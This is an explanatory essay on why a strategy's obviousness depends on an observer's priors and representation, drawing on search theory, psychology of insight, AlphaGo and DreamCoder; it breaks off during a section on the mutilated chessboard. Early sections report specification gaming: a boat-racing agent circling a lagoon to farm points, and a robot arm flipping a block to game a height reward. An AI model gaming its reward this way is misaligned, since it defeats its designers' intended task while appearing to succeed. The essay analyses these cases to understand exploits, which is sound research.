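# Obvious to whom? How an agent's priors and representation decide which strategies it finds

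## One strategy, two observers

In artificial intelligence, a strategy is any course of action that someone or something could take in a task, whether or not anyone intended it. On one view, calling a strategy obvious or surprising describes the speaker's prior beliefs and the concepts they used to think about the task. Researchers who train AI systems tend instead to treat obviousness as a property of the strategy itself. Evidence on this question comes mostly from the psychology of problem solving and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward.

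*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes a much-retold example, a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that a high score would go with finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

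The trained program found an isolated lagoon and steered in a large circle there instead of racing. It knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

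The designers are the people who set the task, and their intended plan was to finish the race. The agent is the program that searches for a way to score well. Training gives it a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it currently observes. Circling the lagoon is the strategy this policy carried out. It is also an exploit, meaning that it scores well on the task as specified but defeats the task's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 such cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead.

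An unexpected strategy is not necessarily an exploit. Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

The designer and the agent are both observers, since each searches for strategies or predicts them. At the start of training they differ in their priors, the probabilities an observer gives to strategies before any feedback from the task. Someone who sits down to a game with boats, a course and rivals gives nearly all the probability to some version of racing, while an agent that starts from scratch gives racing no special weight. The two also differ in representation, the vocabulary of states, actions and concepts in which an observer describes the task. A person already has the concept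 of a race, but a game-playing agent of that period typically took in screen images and put out key presses, and had to learn through training any grouping of those into something like "a lap".

Clark and Amodei partly made this diagnosis. One remedy they considered was to train an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, which might favour finishing because racing games usually do. They remarked that this seems closer to how a human would play. They also noted that an agent that had learned from many games that leaving the road carries little penalty might assume the same in a setting where leaving the road is disastrous.

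The designers thought of the race at once but did not foresee that the agent would end up in the lagoon instead of racing. Which strategy was the obvious one?

The published figures don't quite show that the agent failed to discover it could finish the race. The loop outscored any normal completion of the course, so an agent that had discovered both would still have stayed in the lagoon. OpenAI did not report how often, if ever, the boat crossed the finish line during training. The comparison with human players doesn't settle the question either, because the vast majority of humans, by OpenAI's account, would try to complete the course, which is a different goal from the agent's. The case is good evidence that the designers failed to anticipate the loop, but much weaker evidence that the race was hard for the agent to find. Showing that would require a task in which the intended plan scores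 at least as well as the exploit, or a record of everything the agent tried.

Accounts differ on what the designers got wrong. Krakovna and her co-authors describe the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, and say that poor shaping changed which policy was best. In OpenAI's original account, the points were part of the game, and the designers wrongly assumed that scoring them would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI's account fits the present question better because in it the team misread an incentive that was already visible.

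Nine years later, Clark (2025) recalled in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that Amodei said "I love this boat" when he found the behaviour, because it "explains the safety problem". Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on some confusing reward that only correlates with being helpful. The comparison is fair as a point about rewards, but it is a less reliable guide to which exploits a system will find. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it is trained on any such reward, so its prior and representation should be much closer to its designers' than the boat's were.

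Clark's retelling also changes the role of the fire. In the 2016 account it was a mishap, but Clark now says the boat set itself on fire *so that* it could run over a high-score barrel again. People easily read purpose into a sequence of events once they know how it ends, and the same habit affects judgments of what was obvious.

### What "obvious" can mean

Someone who calls a strategy obvious may mean that it is easy to come up with, so that it would be among the first things an observer tried. They may mean only that it is easy to recognise once somebody else has pointed it out. Or they may be talking about another party, as when a designer says that the agent will obviously race. The main concern here is how easy a strategy is to come up with, since no system can carry out a strategy that its search never reaches. But people often confuse this with how easy it is to recognise, as a word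 puzzle shows.

Take the words *chocolate*, *truth* and *sorry*, and find a fourth word that forms an expression with each of them.

The answer is *bitter*: bitter chocolate, bitter truth, bitterly sorry. It probably looks easy now. The puzzle is translated from one of 100 in Russian that Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues built for *How Difficult Was It?* (2022), which analysed the answers of 120 volunteers. Each volunteer tried fifty puzzles, with a minute for each, and on average solved about half. When a volunteer failed, the researchers showed the answer and asked whether it had brought on an "Aha!" feeling and whether the puzzle had seemed difficult. Volunteers were less likely to call an unsolved puzzle difficult if the answer had given them that feeling, even though they had searched for a minute without finding it. The answer's quick fit with the three words had affected their judgment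 of how hard it was to find.

Moroshkina and colleagues call this a difficulty estimation bias, a tendency to underestimate a problem's difficulty once the solution is known. They did not find the same effect when people had reached the answer themselves, perhaps because people who have just searched for an answer know better how hard it was to find. However, the instructions told volunteers to report an "Aha!" if a revealed answer made them wonder why they hadn't understood it right away. Wondering that is close to judging the puzzle easy, so some of the link between reporting an "Aha!" and judging the puzzle easy may come from the wording.

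The boat circling the lagoon is a similar case. Anyone who watches it can see within seconds why the loop scores well, and may conclude that OpenAI should have seen it coming. But recognizing the loop quickly doesn't show how long the same viewer would have needed to think of it beforehand, given only the game and its scoring rule. The people with the most reason to anticipate the loop did not come up with it.

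These errors belong to a broader family that psychologists call hindsight bias, which doesn't always take the same form. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as *less* foreseeable after learning them than before, the reverse of the usual finding. But, as usual, they remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. The memory error is the one that misleads a designer trying to recall whether they had ever thought of an exploit. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, recommends writing predictions down in advance. He argues that a model should be tested by the probability it gave to what then happened, which people remember as higher than it was.

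Expecting someone else to find a strategy adds a further source of error, because it requires imagining the other party's mind, or whatever it has in place of one. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel et al., 2025) reviews evidence that adults often fail to notice when others lack their opinions or expertise, though its title indicates that this bias can be changed. One version of the bias is the curse of knowledge, which Macmillan Learning's *Artists Demonstrate Our Egocentrism* describes as assuming that what is clear to us will be clear to others. The experiments in the 2025 paper concern people judging other people, who share most of their concepts, whereas a designer who imagines an untrained network "seeing" a racecourse is assuming concepts in common with something much less like a person.

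A designer may fail to expect a strategy because they judged it unlikely or because they never thought of it. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the second is more common where agents exploit errors in a simulator's physics, because the false assumptions behind such tasks are mostly details that "simply never occurred to the designer". In that case the prediction fails because the designer's own search missed the strategy. A designer who hasn't pictured a loop in a lagoon can't estimate how likely it is.

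### How much of it belongs to the observer

The claim that obviousness is relative has a strong form and a moderate one. In the strong form, how obvious a strategy is depends entirely on the observer. Any strategy could be the first idea of one observer and the millionth of another, so a claim that a strategy is obvious is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about surprise in *Think Like Reality*: "Surprise exists in the map, not in the territory." He answers people who call quantum physics weird by saying that physics has been running the same way for billions of years, and that the weird thing is the human expectation that the world consists of little billiard balls. Some observers' expectations are still better than others'. For Yudkowsky, a good model gives high probability to what is the case, so observers who learn from the same world have something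 to converge on. But he is writing about facts, which an observer only has to predict, whereas an observer has to take steps to find a strategy.

In the study of perception, *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* (Felin, Koenderink and Krueger, 2016) comes closest to the strong form. It discusses an experiment in which people counted basketball passes in a film, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took this to show that the mind can be "blind to the obvious". Felin and colleagues reply that the film is full of things just as obvious as the gorilla, such as the colour of the floor, the players' hair and two large letters S on the wall. These are obvious "only if you are looking for them", and a viewer looking for gorillas would presumably lose count of the passes. They conclude that awareness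 has little to do with the nature of the stimulus.

That conclusion goes further than the example supports. Half the viewers did see the gorilla, though nobody had asked them to look for one. The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* reports newer work in which people accurately described some details of things they said they had not noticed. What people are looking for evidently has a large effect on what they perceive, but they also take in some things they aren't looking for.

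*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a debate on the argument published the following year, raised a different objection. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford granted that much of perception has no single true description to recover, but they defended the outside standpoint. A theorist can define a task from outside the system under study, work out the ideal solution, and compare behaviour with it, much as a biologist judges a heart by how well it pumps. The scoring rule in CoastRunners is an outside standard of this kind. Under that rule the loop scores higher than the race whoever is looking, so the payoff depends on the strategy and the task. How much effort it takes to find the loop is still in dispute.

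On the moderate form of the thesis, how hard a strategy is to find depends on both the strategy and the observer. A change of observer changes the difficulty, sometimes enormously, but for any one observer some strategies are harder to find than others, and that ordering may hold across many observers. A defender of this form can point out that hitting a target takes a fairly short run of key presses and earns reward immediately, whereas finishing the course takes a long run. That would be true for any agent that chooses its actions key by key. A defender of the strong form will answer that the argument depends entirely on the agent choosing its actions that way. If the agent instead has a single action that means "follow the course", the long run shrinks to one step.

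Whether that answer succeeds depends on how one counts steps and how hard it is to acquire such an action. This matters to designers because, if the strong form is right, a list of obvious exploits is useless until someone specifies the agent. If the moderate form is right, some exploits are easy for almost any system that searches to find, and a designer could look for those first while knowing very little about the agent.

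## Measuring obviousness as search cost

Claims about how easy a strategy is to find are vague without a way to measure the effort. A convenient measure is search cost, the number of candidates a particular observer tries or examines before reaching the strategy. A strategy is obvious to an observer if its search cost for that observer is low.

### Guessing

The number of attempts is simplest to calculate for an observer who guesses. If each attempt is an independent draw from the observer's prior, and the strategy has probability p under that prior, the observer needs 1/p attempts on average to find it. A strategy with a probability of one in a thousand takes a thousand attempts on average, and the observer never finds a strategy with probability zero.

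The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average. At least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which people who test language models call pass@k. At p = 0.001, the observer has an even chance of succeeding within about 693 attempts, but about one such observer in twenty would still be looking after 3,000. A designer who sees no exploit in 100 trial runs has learned very little about exploits this rare, because that many runs would miss one about 90 percent of the time. A set of 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain it.

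Here p is the probability of the whole strategy. Many slightly different sequences of key presses would count as circling a lagoon, and p is the sum of their probabilities. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves the matching result for plans of several steps. If every attempt runs for at most d steps, and the successful sequences within that limit have a total probability p, the observer takes at most d/p steps on average. An observer who always gives up after ten steps will never find an eleven-step plan, even a very probable one. The paper therefore also analyses attempts of varying length, mostly short with an occasional long one, which need no limit in advance but increase the bound by a logarithmic factor.

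### Searching in order

Unlike a guesser, which may try the same thing twice, a systematic searcher records what it has tried, and its search cost depends on the order in which it examines the options. We can represent the task as a tree. The root is the starting position, each branch is an action, and each node is the sequence of actions that leads to it. Expanding a node means examining it and adding its possible continuations to the list of nodes to examine. The observer's prior is a policy, which assigns a probability to each action at each node. The probability of a node, written π, is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

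A search that always expands the most probable node first may never find a solution that exists. Orseau and colleagues give an example in which the root has two branches, each with probability one half. The left branch is an endless path with only one possible action at each node, so every node on it has probability one half. On the right branch, every node splits in two. The search keeps following the left path and never reaches the nodes on the right whose probability is a quarter or less, even if one of them is the solution.

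Their remedy, Levin tree search, expands the node with the smallest d/π, where d is the node's depth in steps from the root and π is its probability. On the endless left path, d/π rises through 2, 4, 6 and onward, so the search soon turns to the other branch. Levin tree search is guaranteed to reach a target node after expanding at most 1 + d/π nodes, where d and π are the target's values.

To prove the bound, let C be the target's value of d/π. Along any path the depth grows and the probability can't, so d/π always increases, and when the search reaches the target, every node it has expanded has a d/π of at most C. These nodes form a tree, whose tips are the nodes where the search has stopped so far. Since each tip's d/π is at most C, a tip with probability π has a depth of at most C × π. Every expanded node except the root lies on the path to some tip, so the number of expanded nodes is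 at most one plus the sum of the tips' depths, which is at most one plus C times the sum of their probabilities. Each node divides its probability among its continuations, so the tips' probabilities add up to at most 1, and the search expands at most 1 + C nodes.

An upper bound could still be far too pessimistic, so Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) added a lower bound in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*. At least (C/D − 1)/(A − 1) nodes have a cost no higher than the target's, where C is the target's cost, A is the largest number of actions available at any node, and D is the probability-weighted harmonic mean depth of the nodes just beyond the searched region. This result assumes that the search discards no branches, as it might when two paths lead to the same position. They also cite an earlier theorem that for any policy there are sets of problems on which no algorithm can avoid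 a worst case of the order of d/π, so a better search algorithm can't always make up for a poor prior.

If a plan has twelve steps with two possible actions at each, an observer who gives every right step a probability of 0.5 gives the whole plan a probability of 1 in 4,096. The upper bound on the search is then 1 + 12 × 4,096, or about 49,000 expansions. For an observer who gives every right step 0.9, the whole plan has a probability of about 0.28 and the bound is about 43. The two observers' probabilities differ by less than a factor of two at each step, but these factors multiply over twelve steps, so the bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

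The upper bound for the first observer is rather loose. The tree has only 8,191 nodes down to the twelfth level, and the lower bound is about 3,780, so the search actually takes several thousand expansions, which is still far more than 43.

The steps of a real plan are rarely all equally probable to an observer. If the observer gives eleven of the steps a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.0001, the bound rises to about 134,000, which is higher than for the observer who was tossing a coin at every step. One action that the observer would hardly ever consider is enough to make an otherwise routine plan hard to find.

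Length makes a plan much harder to find when the steps are uncertain. A plan of 82 steps with a probability of 0.98 at each has a bound of only about 430, far below the bound for the coin-tossing observer's twelve-step plan. This weakens the argument that the lagoon must have been easier to find than the finish line because it takes fewer key presses. The argument holds for an untrained agent that spreads its probability evenly over the keys, since every extra step multiplies the search effort by the number of keys. Extra length adds much less effort for an agent that has learned which key usually comes next, or for one that has a single action for a whole run of presses.

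In their 2023 experiments, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis tested some of this on puzzles. They trained policies to make d/π small on puzzles already solved, then used those policies in Levin tree search on new ones. They compared two kinds of policy, trained on the same 50,000 puzzles with the same initial search budget. One was a neural network from earlier work. The other multiplied the predictions of many small tables, most of which used only a small patch of the board as input. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 tiles, the search with the tables solved every test puzzle, after an average of 5,667 expansions, while the search with the neural network solved fewer than one in a hundred.

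The gap was much smaller on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Both versions solved every problem, averaging 2,132 and 2,640 expansions. Changing the observer while keeping the search rule fixed made a very large difference on one puzzle and a small one on another. This result fits the moderate form of the thesis better than the strong one.

### Levin's universal search

The method takes its name from the mathematician Leonid Levin, who in 1973 described a way to search through all computer programs for one that solves a given problem. Levin's universal search runs the programs side by side, because some never stop and would hold up the rest. A program of ℓ bits gets about 2^−ℓ of the total running time, so each extra bit halves its share. If the program produces and checks a solution in t steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps. For a 20-bit program that runs for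 a thousand steps, that is about a billion steps.

The base-2 logarithm of this search cost is ℓ + log t, the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce a given output is the output's Kt complexity. The better-known Kolmogorov complexity counts only length, so an output can qualify as simple even if the short program that produces it would run for longer than anyone could wait.

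Levin tree search applies the same arithmetic to plans. The policy's probability π for a sequence of actions replaces the share 2^−ℓ, and, as Orseau and colleagues explain, the depth d of a node replaces running time. The logarithm of d/π is log(1/π) + log d. For the twelve-step plan, that is 12 + 3.6 bits for the coin-tossing observer and 1.8 + 3.6 bits for the better informed one. The plan's length adds the same 3.6 bits for both, so all of the difference comes from the prior.

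Kt refers only to programs, not to an observer, but it still depends on the language the programs are written in, because the language affects their length. If a language has a short name for something, that thing is easier to find. Choosing the language therefore has much the same effect as choosing a prior.

### Expecting a strategy and finding it

When an event to which an observer gave probability π happens, log(1/π) is called the observer's surprisal. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit, and an event with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about ten bits. If the observer draws candidates from the same distribution it uses to make predictions, surprisal is the logarithm of the average number of guesses needed to produce the event.

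Designers are seldom in that position, because they are predicting an agent other than themselves. The strategies a designer would think of depend on the designer's own prior, while those the agent will find depend on the agent's prior. The designer's surprise depends on a third distribution, the designer's model of the agent, which can be wrong about the agent and also differ from what the designer would do in its place.

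A designer may expect an exploit without being able to name it. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the agent will find some way to cheat, and spreads that probability evenly over a thousand ways, most of which she has never spelled out. If the agent cheats, the fact that it cheated carries about 0.15 bits of surprisal, while the particular trick carries about ten. Although she expected cheating, she would have had to search for that trick herself to patch it beforehand. Conversely, a designer may think of an exploit within a minute but dismiss it because she believes the agent will never get that far.

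Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known example with a published probability. Google wrote at the end of the match in March 2016 that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human", which is a surprisal of about 13 bits for anyone who expected AlphaGo to play as people do. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to his only win. A particular human in a particular position can therefore find a move that is improbable under a model of typical human play.

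AlphaGo's design makes it doubtful that the move was easy for the program to find, even if it was hard for people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a version from a few months before the match. A neural network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move, which it did correctly 57 percent of the time. The same network then supplied the prior for AlphaGo's search. The version that beat Lee "used a similar approach", according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). If the network gave a move a very low probability of being played by a human, that move would probably have started with a very low probability in AlphaGo's search too.

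AlphaGo could still find an unlikely move because its search kept updating how it ranked moves. At each step of a simulated continuation, the program picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the move's prior probability and shrinks each time the program tries the move. An unlikely move therefore gets a small bonus and few early visits. If those visits turn out well, its average rises and the search returns to it more often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

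Silver, Huang and colleagues had a stronger network, which they had trained further through games against itself, but it worked less well as a source of priors. They suggest that humans consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. More generally, the prior that picks the best first guess may be a poor place to start a search.

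A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can take far fewer than 10,000 tries to find. A Go board has 361 points, and about 325 of them are still open at move 37, so anyone who tried them one by one would reach the right point within about 325 tries. An observer who works down a list from the most probable option reaches an option of probability p within 1/p tries, because at most 1/p options can be at least that probable. The number of tries also can't exceed the number of options on the list. Surprisal has no such limit, so when there are few options, a choice can be very surprising and still take few tries to find.

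Everyone could see Move 37, but it was hard to recognize as a good move. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Its value became clear only about a hundred moves later. The move is therefore better evidence about the effort of judging candidates than about the effort of thinking of them.

### The price of leaving a prior

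Decision theory offers a similar measure. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object that the standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to pick the best option but ignores the effort of finding it. That advice is useless to an agent with a million options and time to look at only a few. Their agent draws options at random from a prior and stops at one that is good enough. In a simulation with a million options, they found that longer searches brought diminishing gains. They also point out that the total number of options makes no difference as long as the proportions of good and bad ones stay the same. This agrees with the 1/p rule, which depends only on how much of the prior's probability falls on acceptable options.

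The general theory measures the effort of deliberation by how far the agent's final choice moves away from its prior. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) writes the prior as ρ and the policy after deliberation as π, and measures the distance between them by the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

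D(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/ρ(a)], summed over the actions a.

For each action, the formula compares the new probability with the old one and weights the result by how often the agent now takes the action. An agent with no resources for deliberation acts on its prior, while one with unlimited resources picks the best action whatever its prior was. Real agents fall in between and can depart from their priors by only a limited number of bits.

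The connection with search cost appears when the agent settles on a single strategy with certainty. If its prior gave that strategy probability p, the sum reduces to log(1/p), the strategy's surprisal under that prior. For the twelve-step plan, this is 12 bits for one observer and 1.8 for the other. Unlike Levin's measure, it doesn't add 3.6 bits for the plan's length. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, a 2011 paper that proposed trading utility against this divergence, leaves the relation to computing time and memory for later work. The bits measure information, and converting them into hours or processor cycles requires further assumptions about how the agent searches.

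Unlike a count of attempts, the theory takes into account how much utility a strategy yields. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats planning as a change from a prior policy to a new one, with a penalty for the change measured in the same units as utility. Suppose an agent's prior gives an exploit a probability of one in a thousand. Switching to it completely requires about ten bits of information, so the switch is worthwhile only if the exploit yields more utility than the agent's usual behaviour by at least about ten times the penalty per bit. Two agents with identical priors could therefore behave differently if deliberation carries a larger penalty for one than for the other. A designer needs some idea of how much search the agent can do and how much utility the exploit offers, as well as the agent's prior.

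This theory describes how a limited agent ought to trade reward against effort. We would need empirical evidence to tell whether a given trained system behaves as if it were making this trade-off.

### Judging candidates and learning from them

All of these counts treat every candidate as if it took the same amount of work to examine. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can work out the utility of any option in a constant number of steps. In Levin tree search, the environment signals a solution as soon as the search reaches one. Neither assumption is safe for a designer at a desk. An agent in a simulator tries a strategy and gets a score back at once, but a designer who thinks of the same strategy has to work out in her head what would happen and how many points it would earn. Even with the same prior as the agent, she would get through far fewer candidates in a day.

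With language models, evaluating candidates can add directly to the number of queries. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, have small models solve puzzles by building a tree whose branches are short pieces of reasoning. Earlier methods usually ask the model to propose each piece and then ask it again whether the piece is any good, so every candidate takes two queries. Pendurkar and Sharon instead use Levin tree search, guided by the probabilities the model gave its own proposals, which removes the second query.

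On a set of logic problems, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 70.4 percent correctly with Levin tree search and 49.0 percent with a depth-first search that follows the most promising branch to its end before trying another. The advantage was smaller in other tests, and on an array-sorting task the same model scored 47 percent with both methods.

Because the search skips the evaluation, it stops at the first complete answer, right or wrong. The guarantee therefore limits how much searching it takes to reach some answer, not necessarily a correct one. On block-stacking problems that take four steps, the smallest model got only 2.4 percent right with either method. The search also keeps at most three proposals at each point. If the right step isn't among them, the solution is no longer in the tree, and searching that tree further won't find it.

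The other large omission is learning. The 1/p rule assumes that p stays constant during the search, as it would if a failed attempt carried no information beyond the fact that it failed. If the task in the twelve-step example confirms each right step as soon as the observer takes it, the coin-tossing observer needs two tries per step on average, or 24 in all, instead of 4,096 attempts at the complete plan. The better informed observer needs about 13 tries. Feedback at every step reduces the gap between the two observers from more than a thousandfold to less than twofold.

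How much the prior matters therefore depends partly on the task. If the reward comes only at the end, the agent has to find the whole plan using its prior alone, and small differences at each step multiply. Even an agent with a poor prior can make progress if it receives rewards along the way. In CoastRunners, the agent earned points for each target, so hitting one by accident already gave it an incentive to return. That probably made the loop much easier to learn than its initial probability would suggest.

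In reinforcement learning, the prior changes during training. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained without any human games, began with random moves. For each position, its network assigned probabilities to the possible moves, a tree search improved them, and training adjusted the network towards the improved probabilities, so the next search started from a better prior. With around 300 legal moves a turn, random play has about a one in 10^25 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten moves. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, far too few to find such a sequence by luck, yet it rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human professionals use.

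AlphaGo Zero picked up human knowledge of Go in a different order from people. The ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things people learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

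## How abstractions change the cost, and how far the relativity goes

A beginner at Go who has learned the ladder, a capturing sequence, can consider the whole sequence in one step, while a player who hasn't learned it has to find each move separately. The ladder is an abstraction, a reusable unit that stands for many smaller steps. Concepts, subroutines, lemmas and intermediate goals can also serve as abstractions. Abstractions can change how much work a search takes so greatly that they are the best argument for the strong form of the thesis, that obviousness depends entirely on the observer.

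### Fewer steps, more options

An observer who builds a plan step by step, with b plausible options at every step, has b^d possible plans of d steps, so the search effort grows roughly as breadth (b) to the power of depth (d). An abstraction that replaces several steps with one reduces the depth, but it also increases the breadth because the observer has one more option to consider at every step.

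Suppose a programming language has ten basic functions and a program needs 32 calls to them. There are 10^32 sequences of that length. Now suppose the observer has twenty more functions, which shorten the program to five calls. Each call now has 30 options, but there are only 30^5, or about 24 million, sequences of five calls. Shortening the program matters far more than the extra options because the number of calls is the exponent. The observer would need about 2.5 million functions before the five-call program was as hard to find as the 32-call version was with ten.

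The new routines make some other programs harder to find. A program that still needs 32 calls to the basic functions is now one of 30^32 sequences, nearly two quadrillion times as many as before. The observer can limit this loss by learning where each routine tends to be useful, because a routine adds little to the breadth wherever the observer gives it almost no probability.

### A library that grows

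*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) described a system that learned such routines by itself. For each task, it received a few examples, such as unsorted lists of numbers paired with their sorted versions, and searched for a program that turned the inputs into the outputs. Its prior favoured programs that were short in its current language, so every new routine changed the prior as well as the representation.

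DreamCoder worked in repeated rounds. It first searched for programs, trying the most probable ones first, with a neural network estimating from the examples which functions were likely to help. Then it rewrote the programs it had found in many equivalent forms and looked for shared pieces. It added a piece to its library if that reduced the combined length of the library and the programs. Finally it trained the network, half on tasks from the training set and half on invented tasks made by running random programs built from the library. Ellis and colleagues remark that a larger library makes the search shallower but broader, while a better network makes it narrower.

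The rewriting was necessary because programs that share an idea often look nothing alike. For example, DreamCoder had found one clumsy program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. The two contained the same piece only after rewriting. Programmers call this piece *map*, and it applies a given function to each item in a list. The two programs had about 10^14 possible rewritings. Going through them one by one would have taken centuries, but DreamCoder stored them in a compact structure of about a million nodes, which it could calculate in minutes.

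In their main experiment on lists, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 218 problems, half for training and half for testing. DreamCoder began with a standard set of functions and built about twenty more. It learned *filter*, which keeps the items that pass a test, and used it to write a routine for the largest number in a list. From that it built a routine for the nth largest number, which it used to sort a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The sorting program has five calls, and after six rounds of learning DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes of search. The same program written in the initial functions has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years.

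A trained network guided the ten-minute search, while the estimate of 10^72 years is for a search without guidance, so comparing the two times doesn't isolate the library's contribution. The estimate also assumes an observer that has to find the whole program at once and never learns from anything else. DreamCoder started without the library too, but it got to sorting by first solving easier problems whose solutions it could reuse as parts. Training typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The amount of computation a learning observer needs to find a strategy therefore also depends on which other tasks it has already encountered.

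Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder's two kinds of learning by removing each in turn. In two of the domains, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60 percent. The full system also did better than versions that simply stored complete solutions in the library. A stored solution adds an option at every step but shortens a new program only if that program contains it. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards.

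Deeper libraries, in which routines call other learned routines, were associated with more solved problems (a correlation of 0.79). Training time may explain part of this correlation, since both depth and success increased during training.

In another experiment, DreamCoder received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities but no concept of a vector or a force. After eight rounds it had learned 93 percent of the laws and identities. It had built routines for adding vectors and measuring their length, and a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. People would recognise these concepts, but the laws came from human study sheets, which weakens this as evidence of convergence.

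### Subgoals

An abstraction can also reduce the work of a search without shortening the plan, if it lets the searcher recognise that it is partway to a solution. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree in which every node has two branches and the only solution is at depth 100. Without further information, a search may have to go through all 2^100 nodes at that depth. Suppose that 1,000 nodes at depth 50 are marked as clues and that the solution is below one of them. The searcher can recognise a clue only when it reaches it.

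A simple method is to find all the clues first and then start a new search from each. In the worst case this takes about 1,001 × 2^51 visits, more than 500 billion times fewer than 2^100. A searcher that has to get both halves of the path right in a single attempt faces 2^50 × 2^50 possibilities. If it can stop at a clue and begin again, the visits for each search are added rather than multiplied, so the total is much smaller even though 999 of the 1,000 clues are misleading.

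Ordinary Levin tree search can't use the clues in this way and needs at least 2^99 visits in the worst case. The paper's new algorithm in effect starts a Levin tree search from every node it visits and divides its effort among them according to weights. If the original search takes time T and there are q well-placed restart points, the new one takes time on the order of q × T^(1/q) at best. When T is a trillion steps and q is four, that is about 4,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Orseau and colleagues expect that a system could learn the weights from data, but leave that for later work.

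The improvement depends on recognising a clue and not trusting it too much. Programs like AlphaZero, which learn games by playing against themselves, tend to spend most of their time below the first node that gives a high reward. Orseau and colleagues note that if that reward is misleading, such a program may take time doubly exponential in the solution's depth to recover.

Subgoals are similar to the step-by-step feedback that reduced 4,096 attempts to 24 in the twelve-step example, except that the observer can supply the feedback. A mathematician who proves a promising lemma has a new starting point, even without any external reward. Another observer working on the same theorem may reach the lemma without noticing that it is useful.

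### The mutilated chessboard

In one puzzle, the solver removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares.

Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. Someone who thinks of counting colours can prove this in a few more steps, but without that idea they may keep trying arrangements for a very long time.

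John McCarthy proposed the problem in 1964 as a "tough nut" for automatic theorem provers, and Heule, Kiesl and Biere explain in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* why it remained one. The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to set true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. The usual encoding has a variable for each possible domino position, and its clauses require every square to be covered by exactly one domino. A 20 × 20 board gives 760 variables and 2,552 clauses. None of the clauses refer to colour, so a solver would have to invent the colours to use the colouring argument. At a 2018 competition for SAT solvers, no entrant solved the two largest boards within 5,000 seconds, even though the largest was only 20 × 20.

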